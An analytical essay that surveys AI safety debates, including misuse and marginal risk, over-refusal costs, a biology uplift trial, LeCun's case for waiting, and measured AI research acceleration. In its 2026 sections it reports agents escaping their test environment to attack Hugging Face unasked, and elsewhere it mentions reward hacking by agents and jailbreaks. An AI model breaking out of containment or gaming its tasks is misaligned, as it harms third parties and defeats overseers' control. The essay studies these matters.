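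The choice of measure matters as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Across language models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent for one measure of calibration, the Brier score, but 20.1 per cent for another, the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated.

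These results don't mean that half of all safety papers are ordinary research under a new name. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas many safety papers keep the model fixed and test a technique on it. A technique that makes a given model more truthful is useful even if larger models tend to be more truthful anyway. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers have often ignored the norm of keeping the model fixed, and that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models alone won't solve. That is a good argument about what to study, but it is little evidence of how many papers are mislabeled.

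The conference count excludes some of the suspect work, because it puts truthfulness and reliability in a separate class. Alignment training and scalable oversight, where Ren and colleagues found high correlations, make up 27 per cent of the safety papers. Red-teaming makes up 12 per cent and deals largely with the kinds of attack for which they found low or negative correlations. They did not test interpretability, the largest subfield, because it has no well-established benchmarks.

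The growth is substantial even under a pessimistic assumption. If half of the 370 safety papers in 2024 were really ordinary research and all 101 in 2023 were genuine, the number of genuine papers would still have risen by 83 per cent, to 185, in a year when the conferences grew by 35 per cent.

ChatGPT and access to models are therefore the best-supported causes of the jump in 2024. The evidence is much weaker for 2025 and 2026, when governments, donors, famous warnings and better models could each have brought people into the field.

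### The surge of 2026

The order of events is clearer in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher total the next day, and the number passed 1,300 within a week.

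As The Decoder explains, the signers asked for the technical and political means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause. They wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers disagree among themselves, and such a request can attract both people who want to slow down at once and people who hope never to need to. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's endorsement, which places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

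The wider public reacted most strongly when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In an interview reported in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said that systems were improving very quickly, that nobody yet knew how to control them safely, and that a race might leave too little time to find out. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that his posts had been viewed more than 170 million times by 14 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and cited the July attack as a major reason.

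Earlier warnings like Coxon's had less effect. Hindustan Times suggests this is because they were predictions, while Coxon's followed documented cases of AI systems escaping the environments meant to contain them. Campaigners had also begun to pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that ControlAI, an advocacy group, had sponsored an episode of a popular YouTube science show that drew 1.8 million views. Coxon's posts on X drew about 100 times as many, although a view there may mean only that somebody scrolled past.

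Polls suggest that the events of September reached voters more than the attack itself had. The pollster David Shor, quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole year before. The attack on Hugging Face had been public for well over a month when Coxon resigned. His resignation, his colleagues' support and Amodei's essay came so close together that the poll can't show which mattered most.

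In the same polling, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent thought the same of widespread job losses in the next five to ten years. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance, about level with crime. Some of the interest has little to do with catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes a growing backlash over the effect of AI on prices, jobs and education.

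Politicians and the press responded within days. By 10 September, dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere were calling for new rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). The Verge headlined its report that month *Inside the suddenly explosive world of AI safety*. Donald Trump had already suggested further controls after the July attack, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office had called for mandatory rules on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

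Expert opinion gave them some support. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe before 2030. However, the survey's definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

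None of this can explain the rise in safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, because those papers were submitted by September 2025 and January 2026 respectively, months before the attack. ICLR 2027 is the first main conference where papers responding to the attack could appear.

Training people for the hardest jobs may take much longer. METR, a research charity in Berkeley that tests what frontier models can do without human help, investigated the July attack with another charity. Business Standard reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR's problem was a shortage of talent rather than money. METR had around 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million, or roughly $2 million for each of those employees. In a hiring notice, METR said that its tests of whether AI can automate AI research were limited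 mainly by a shortage of researchers with substantial machine-learning experience.

The salaries suggest that METR is competing with AI companies for the same few people, so money and talent aren't entirely separate problems. Still, most people who publish a first safety paper don't have the experience METR needs, and the rise in papers has not ended METR's talent shortage.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

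Some critics think AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because it helps them. A company that warns its product might destroy the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and strict rules could burden small competitors more than large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tentatively planned to sell shares to the public as soon as the end of 2026, at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times. A columnist in Mint's *AI race* objects to "cult-like deference toward all-powerful computer systems" and notes that Anthropic described existential dangers in its prospectus for investors.

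Critics can also point to the companies' political conduct. OpenAI endorsed the July statement, but its president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against people who want regulation (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026).

thezvi replies that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. If these warnings were good marketing, the companies would want their employees to repeat them. The letter of June 2024 supports this, because its signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, as The Hill reported. Some employees also have a lot to lose. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give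 up all his shares for a one per cent better chance of survival. And OpenAI decided to delay its sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), which is an odd result for a marketing campaign.

This reply is convincing about employees such as Coxon, who gave up his job. It is less convincing about the companies, because an executive may want to publicise the dangers in general while keeping staff quiet about the company's own failures. Executives can also be sincerely afraid and still prefer rules that happen to suit them. The prospectus is poor evidence for either side, since companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't. People who oppose a slowdown have interests too. One of the most prominent opponents is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips that most AI companies use.

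Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had co-authors on at most a tenth of the safety papers at the three conferences. If they drove the rest of the growth, they did so indirectly, through the models they released, the researchers they trained and the problems they made well known.

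## The view that safety depends on where and how a model is used

The best-known case for this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that developers can't build protection against misuse into a model, because the same output may be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. Their argument works well for fraud and propaganda, where criminals and honest people make the same requests, but less well for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, or for a model that does damage nobody asked for.

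### What the model doesn't know

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. One such email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to click on a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, so the text can contain nothing malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show the model that page. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information.

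A model asked to write an email about an urgent deadline can refuse, which would also get in the way of ordinary marketing, or it can comply and help some criminals. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 people who ask for such an email are criminals. Their requests look like everyone else's, so a model that refuses half of all requests stops about five criminals and turns away about 4,995 honest people. A more intelligent model would do no better, because it would still lack the information needed to tell the criminals from the honest people.

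This would still be true if developers had fixed every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules), since the criminal in the example doesn't need the model to break any. A propagandist could likewise ask a perfectly truthful model to summarise real news, then add misleading context himself. The essay cites research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

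Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their claim. Their essay is mainly about misuse, though they think the argument also applies in many cases, less strongly, to bias, accidents and hostile inputs. They set aside people's reliance on bad legal or medical advice, where they agree that it makes sense to study the model. Within misuse, they make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

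They originally listed sexual images of adults who had not consented as a further exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture has consented, so this case has the same problem as phishing. They accepted the correction but added that many developers block all requests for nudes, which they considered a worthwhile trade. This is a significant concession because it means a model can block some kinds of misuse without information about the context, as long as people can do without the innocent requests it also blocks. Whether a safeguard belongs in the model then depends on how valuable those innocent requests are.

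The essay makes four recommendations. First, most defences should be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already are for phishing. Second, anyone assessing a model should look at its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. Third, red teams should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and find out what attackers can now achieve with it, so that defenders get early warning. Fourth, outsiders should lead that work, because a developer that turned its own model into the best possible hacking tool would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something dangerous, which gives it a reason not to try.

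Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from monitoring than from refusals. An investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account together, and sometimes the attack that followed, whereas a model has to judge each request as it arrives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the missing context by checking who is asking, using evidence that is hard to fake, such as proof that the user works at a particular institution. This should help more in biology, where legitimate users usually have an employer who can vouch for them, than with emails, which almost everybody writes.

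Safety engineers reached a similar position within their own field. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats safety as a property of a whole system in its technical, physical and social surroundings. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, extends this view to institutions. He would ask what an organisation gains from using a system, whether it has the staff and legal safeguards to use it well, whether people can challenge its decisions, and whether anyone monitors it for new harms. One of his examples is a hiring system that marked candidates down for having attended women's colleges. This example only partly supports him, because the system had learned the bias from past hiring decisions, so an engineer could have found it in the model before any employer used it.

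### How much risk a model adds

The idea of marginal risk comes from a framework that Narayanan and Kapoor had just published with 23 co-authors. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. After that come the evidence that open models add to the risk and an estimate of how easily people could defend against the addition. The analyst finishes by stating the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

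| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools, and need only one flaw | People have long used Photoshop; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
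| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, use several layers of protection and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software has spread widely |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case in which malicious users succeeded with open models | Vast numbers of images, models tailored to specific people, and several real cases of harm |
| Ease of defence | AI improves defensive tools too, and defenders have better access to their own systems | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread; platforms can still remove tailored models and images |
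| Main assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and more capable models don't change the balance dramatically | People will go on misusing models that are already out, some of them on platforms that moderators can't reach |

They rated the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Hackers already had good tools, which their targets could also use. The image models let unskilled people do something new to victims who had little defence. Capability had little to do with the ratings, since the models rated riskier can run on a phone.

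Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out some of these steps or covered them only in part. Those six studies aren't enough by themselves to establish that open models increase the risk to society, though the gaps don't make them wrong.

The framework has gaps, most of which its inventors acknowledge. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and its inventors did not apply it to AI takeover scenarios. The choice of baseline is another problem. If analysts compare each new model only with the last one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. The framework allows analysts to avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before language models existed.

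### The rating for cyber risk in 2026

The low rating for software flaws no longer holds for the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, writes that the model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. *Mythos, Measured* (Mundakkal, 2026), a sceptical review by the technology chief of an IT company, accepts two of the results as confirmed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network from start to finish. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it could trace to a single Mythos evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face, which was real rather than simulated, followed in July.

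The rating was reasonable for the open models of early 2024. But it relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and Mythos found flaws much faster than people could fix them. jessleao writes in the newsletter *Holy Mythos* that developers had fully patched less than one per cent of the potential flaws when Anthropic announced the model. jessleao adds that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had working attacks the next morning. Both claims are second-hand, though the first fits the number of flaws Borah describes.

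The other assumption, that defenders would have better access to the best tools, held for Mythos because Anthropic limited it to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Mozilla could fix Firefox before most attackers had anything comparable. This was a success for early warning, which the 2024 essay recommended. But it also depended heavily on the developer's decision about who could have the model, whereas the essay had suggested that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety.

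Some evidence supports the emphasis on context. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that a language model without tools makes little progress on advanced work such as reverse-engineering malware. Most of the security experiments with Mythos used a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. A tester who tried Mythos only as a chatbot would have underestimated it. But harnesses are easy to obtain, so developers have little chance of stopping an attacker by restricting access to them.

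Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They note that fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it breaks, have for years been better than any human at finding flaws. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. They concede that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

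The history of fuzzers gives good reason to expect that makers of well-funded software will cope. It is less reassuring for a hospital whose small technical staff has to install every patch on old machines. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks, so organisations like this hospital don't have long to prepare.

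### Biological weapons and laboratory work

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

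The best test of this claim is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

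Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These low rates support the essay, because more than nine in ten people failed even though everyone had the internet, half also had AI, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

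Some details fit the essay less well. Growing cells, one of its examples of a hard step, was fairly easy. In the internet-only group, 55 per cent of participants managed it, compared with 69 per cent in the AI group. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants lacked correct information. They had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often got the sequences wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer such errors, so the obstacle may shrink.

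The trial also can't rule out a sizeable benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with AI got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

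For novices in 2025, laboratory work was probably the main obstacle, and missing or wrong information was a smaller one that better models could remove. The trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do, or a novice with a 2026 model. It also doesn't show that safeguards are useless, since the participants used models without filters. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

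### When a safeguard belongs in the model

Two months after the 2024 essay, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks the essay makes several important points and some mistakes. In his view, some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thinks deciding where a safeguard belongs takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

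The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is useful and that their rule has exceptions, so they and O'Keefe differ mainly on how common and important those exceptions are. Comparing the value of the innocent requests with the harm of the others, as in the footnote on nude images, is a good way to settle particular cases. This comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on emails, news summaries and most programming help, where refusals would deny a great many people something they need.

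O'Keefe has the stronger case on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for them, one mistake could be catastrophic, and a developer can still give verified researchers access. An attacker could get help with the ordinary biology anyway, but the project becomes harder if the model won't help with the most dangerous step.

Agents also weaken the argument that a model has too little context to recognize misuse. An agent that builds the fake web page, writes the email and collects the passwords has enough information to identify the fraud and refuse. A careful criminal can split the job between separate sessions or models, but that takes more effort and skill than asking for everything at once.

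The model matters most when the danger is misalignment. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Better isolation would have stopped them, so the context mattered. But a company that relies on isolation alone needs it to work every time, and a model less prone to breaking out would have been safer even with the same faulty isolation.

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three places to limit what a model can do: the training data, the model's weights, and the checks on inputs, outputs and actions once the model is running. Each has its own weaknesses, so the paper recommends using all three. Developers have fewer options when a model's weights are public, because users control everything around the model and can retrain it to stop refusing. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may then be the safeguard that lasts longest.

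### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument from misuse to the future of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society slowly, over decades, and to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. New methods matter only once companies have built products with them and people have changed how they work, and both take time. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

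"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and one of its examples shows why it should be. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection.

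Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. If so, slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, even when research speeds up. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

The argument about slow adoption doesn't cover everyone. Criminals don't have to reorganise a company before they use a new model, as the two authors accept in their 2026 essay. AI companies can use their own models internally as soon as they have trained them. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so it caused harm before what most people would call deployment. If a test with a route to the internet counts as a deployment context, a company needs safeguards well before release.

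Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay answers Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts much of their case on jobs. By their account, he thinks AI's risks are unusual enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They call a measure extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and more so if it does several of these. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models and might end up controlling which research people could publish.

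They would put the money into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For computer security, this means using AI to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies, and paying people who report them. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to defeat these checks. They don't reject every restriction. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they call American export controls on chips a modest measure.

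Their plan depends on governments, and they admit that the American government has done little of this work and is not known for doing it well. Restricting a few companies is quicker. The few months this gains could be very useful, as they were for Firefox, but only if somebody uses them to fix things.

### What researchers would do differently

If this view is right, research on misuse should focus more on real attackers and defenders. Many experiments in adversarial robustness and red-teaming measure whether an attack gets a model to give a forbidden answer. It would be more useful to measure what attackers can do with that answer that they couldn't do before. This would require trials with human participants, like the one in biology, and tests of complete attacks with the tools that real attackers use.

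Monitoring would also get more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence on how well monitoring catches misuse, so even basic measurements would be valuable. Better safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would be valuable too. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes applying them to whole systems, whether they contain a narrow tool or a frontier model, and matching the effort to the risk.

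On this view, a model's general capability is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. The sepsis tool was far less capable than a chatbot, but it could do more harm in a hospital than a frontier model could do by summarising text in an office. Researchers would need to know where organisations use AI, what happens when it fails and who would notice.

Much of the work would go to people who don't think of themselves as AI safety researchers, such as email-security engineers and staff at companies that make synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders helps against a dangerous pathogen whether or not AI helped design it, so screening is worth doing even if we are unsure how dangerous AI will become. Screening does much less about a misaligned agent inside the company that built it. In that case, the context is the company's own network, permissions and monitoring, which outside researchers rarely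 get to examine.

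## The view that work on superhuman AI can wait

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is too early to work out how to control machines smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build one. His argument is strong against research that depends on the details of a future design, but much weaker against research that takes many years or applies to several designs. Evidence from November 2026 on the pace of AI development also makes it harder to count on a long warning before such machines are built.

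### The turbojet comparison

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that researchers first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 who wanted to make it safe to fly hundreds of passengers across the oceans at close to the speed of sound. That person could have done very little before the turbojet existed. Airliners later became extremely safe because engineers spent decades carefully building aircraft, finding out what went wrong and improving them.

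The history of jet airliners fits this view well. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators pressurised a fuselage over and over in a tank of water and found that repeated flights had cracked the metal of the cabin. An engineer in 1925 had no pressurised airliners to study and might well have spent ten years working on propellers and wooden wings instead.

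The comparison also depends on LeCun's view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. If they were going to, researchers would already have the equivalent of the turbojet and could start refining it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks the industry has wrongly bet hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching that level.

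He explains why in an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). A language model learns to predict the next word, which is feasible because there are only so many words. Nobody can predict every detail of the next frame of a video, so the same method works badly on the physical world. Experts can train a model to answer common questions, but there will always be unusual ones it has never seen. Above all, language models lack what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts the result of an action:

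$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state of the world, $a_t$ is a possible action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. A system with a good $f$ can predict the results of many sequences of actions and pick one that achieves a given goal. LeCun has a commercial interest in this claim because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build such systems. The companies he criticises also have an interest in denying it.

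LeCun doesn't reject safety work. At Brown, he said agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous. He wants to make systems safe by design, and for several years he has proposed building "guardrails" into their planning. Before acting, a planner with a world model could discard any plan whose predicted result breaks a rule.

This would be better than training a model on examples of bad behaviour and hoping that it generalises. But the planner will still hurt someone if it fails to predict the injury, or if it finds a harmful plan that the rules don't cover. Researchers can already study both problems in small planners.

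### When waiting is safe

Someone could accept everything LeCun says about jets and still want to start early, because research takes time. Let $W$ be the number of years between a usable warning and the first dangerous system, where "usable" means clear enough for researchers and funders to act on. Let $L$ be the number of years the necessary research takes. Waiting for the warning is safe only if

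$$W\ge L$$

If, for illustration, $W=2$ and $L=5$, researchers who wait for the warning will finish three years too late. To finish on time, they would have to start three years before the warning, while the evidence was still unclear.

Uncertainty makes waiting riskier than it looks from the averages. Suppose the warning time $W$ is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 10 years, and the time the research takes, $L$, is independently equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8 years. Both average five years, but the research comes too late in five of the nine combinations. If the longest possible warning were 16 years instead of 10, the average warning would rise to seven years, but waiting would still fail in five cases, because the extra time would come only in cases where the research already finishes in time. Starting three years before the warning reduces the failures to three in nine, and starting seven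 years before removes them.

The two quantities may also change together. If AI progress doubles in speed, a warning of four years shrinks to two. Research might speed up as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. If both doubled in speed, the delay in the example would get shorter. But a lot of safety research is hard to check automatically, and training people or agreeing on rules may take as long as it does now.

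LeCun could answer that early research on the wrong design has little value. This is a serious objection, and it fits into the same calculation. Suppose a year of early work is worth a fraction $r$ of a year's work after the warning. A head start of $H$ years then counts as only $rH$, and the research is ready in time if

$$W+rH\ge L$$

With $W=2$ and $L=5$, researchers need a head start of three years if early work is fully useful, six if it is half as useful, and 30 if it is a tenth as useful. The last case is close to Ord's 2014 guess about specific research. If that guess held for all early research, LeCun would be close to right in practice, because hardly anyone would fund 30 years of early work to save three years later.

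### Which older ideas carried over

Language models are a fair test of how useful early work is, because much of the older safety research was done with quite different systems in mind.

| Older idea | Systems researchers had in mind | What happened with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human preferences | Simulated robots and Atari games | It became a standard way to train chatbots |
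| Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | Cleaning robots and game players | Agents do it in tests and programming tasks |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | Image classifiers | Similar attacks work on chatbots, but many defences for images don't |
| Interpretability | Image classifiers | The aim and some methods carried over, but researchers had to develop new tools |
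| Working out people's goals by watching them | Robots that assist people | Developers make little direct use of it |
| Theorems about agents that maximise a fixed goal | Idealised reasoners | Developers make little direct use of them, since they don't write such a goal into a language model |

Training from human preferences is the clearest success. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour was better. They then trained one model to predict the answers and used its predictions as scores to train another. LeCun himself describes the language-model version, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust it to produce more of the good ones. ChatGPT came out five years after the 2017 paper, so an $L$ of five years isn't far-fetched. But the developers also wanted a better product, and might have found the method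 later without any interest in safety.

Ideas about how to train, test or attack almost any learning system remained useful after the change of design, but most of those that relied on a particular internal structure didn't. Some early worries also lost force. Writers used to illustrate the danger with machines that took requests absurdly literally, whereas language models usually understand what people mean. Some of those writers reply that they were always more afraid of a machine that understood people but didn't care.

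So $r$ has been high for some work and close to zero for other work. We can't estimate an average from the table, because it is a small selection and people remember the ideas that succeeded. But the table is evidence against LeCun's rejoinder as a general rule.

LeCun's own proposal complicates the rejoinder further, because a planner that searches for actions to achieve an explicit objective is more like the idealised agents in those old theorems than a language model is. If he is right about which design will succeed, some of the research that language models seemed to make obsolete could become useful again.

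### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

LeCun's opponents have reason to fear that there will be little warning if AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. METR and OpenAI published measurements of this speedup in November 2026, and their results look very different.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes their main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance,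 according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Mother Jones notes that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

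OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Both companies use a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Russian technology site iXBT gives OpenAI's result in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

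| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Comparison | Anthropic's rate before October 2025 | Epoch's estimate for leading models since late 2024 |
| Result | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 16.4 points a year, against 14 |
| Increase | 90% | 17% |

The comparisons use different baselines, which exaggerates the gap. METR compares one period with the period before it. Epoch's 14 points is a trend that includes much of the recent period, so any recent acceleration raises the baseline too. As a rough illustration, if the 14 points were an average over two years and the second year's rate was 16.4, the first year's rate would be 11.6, making the second year 1.4 times as fast. This treats OpenAI's models and Epoch's as a single series, which they aren't, so it shows only how much the choice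 of baseline can matter.

METR's result also depends on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 according to how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it added data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, but these two reports can't establish by how much.

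Employees' own impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. One reason to doubt such estimates is that speed on individual tasks doesn't translate directly into useful results. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

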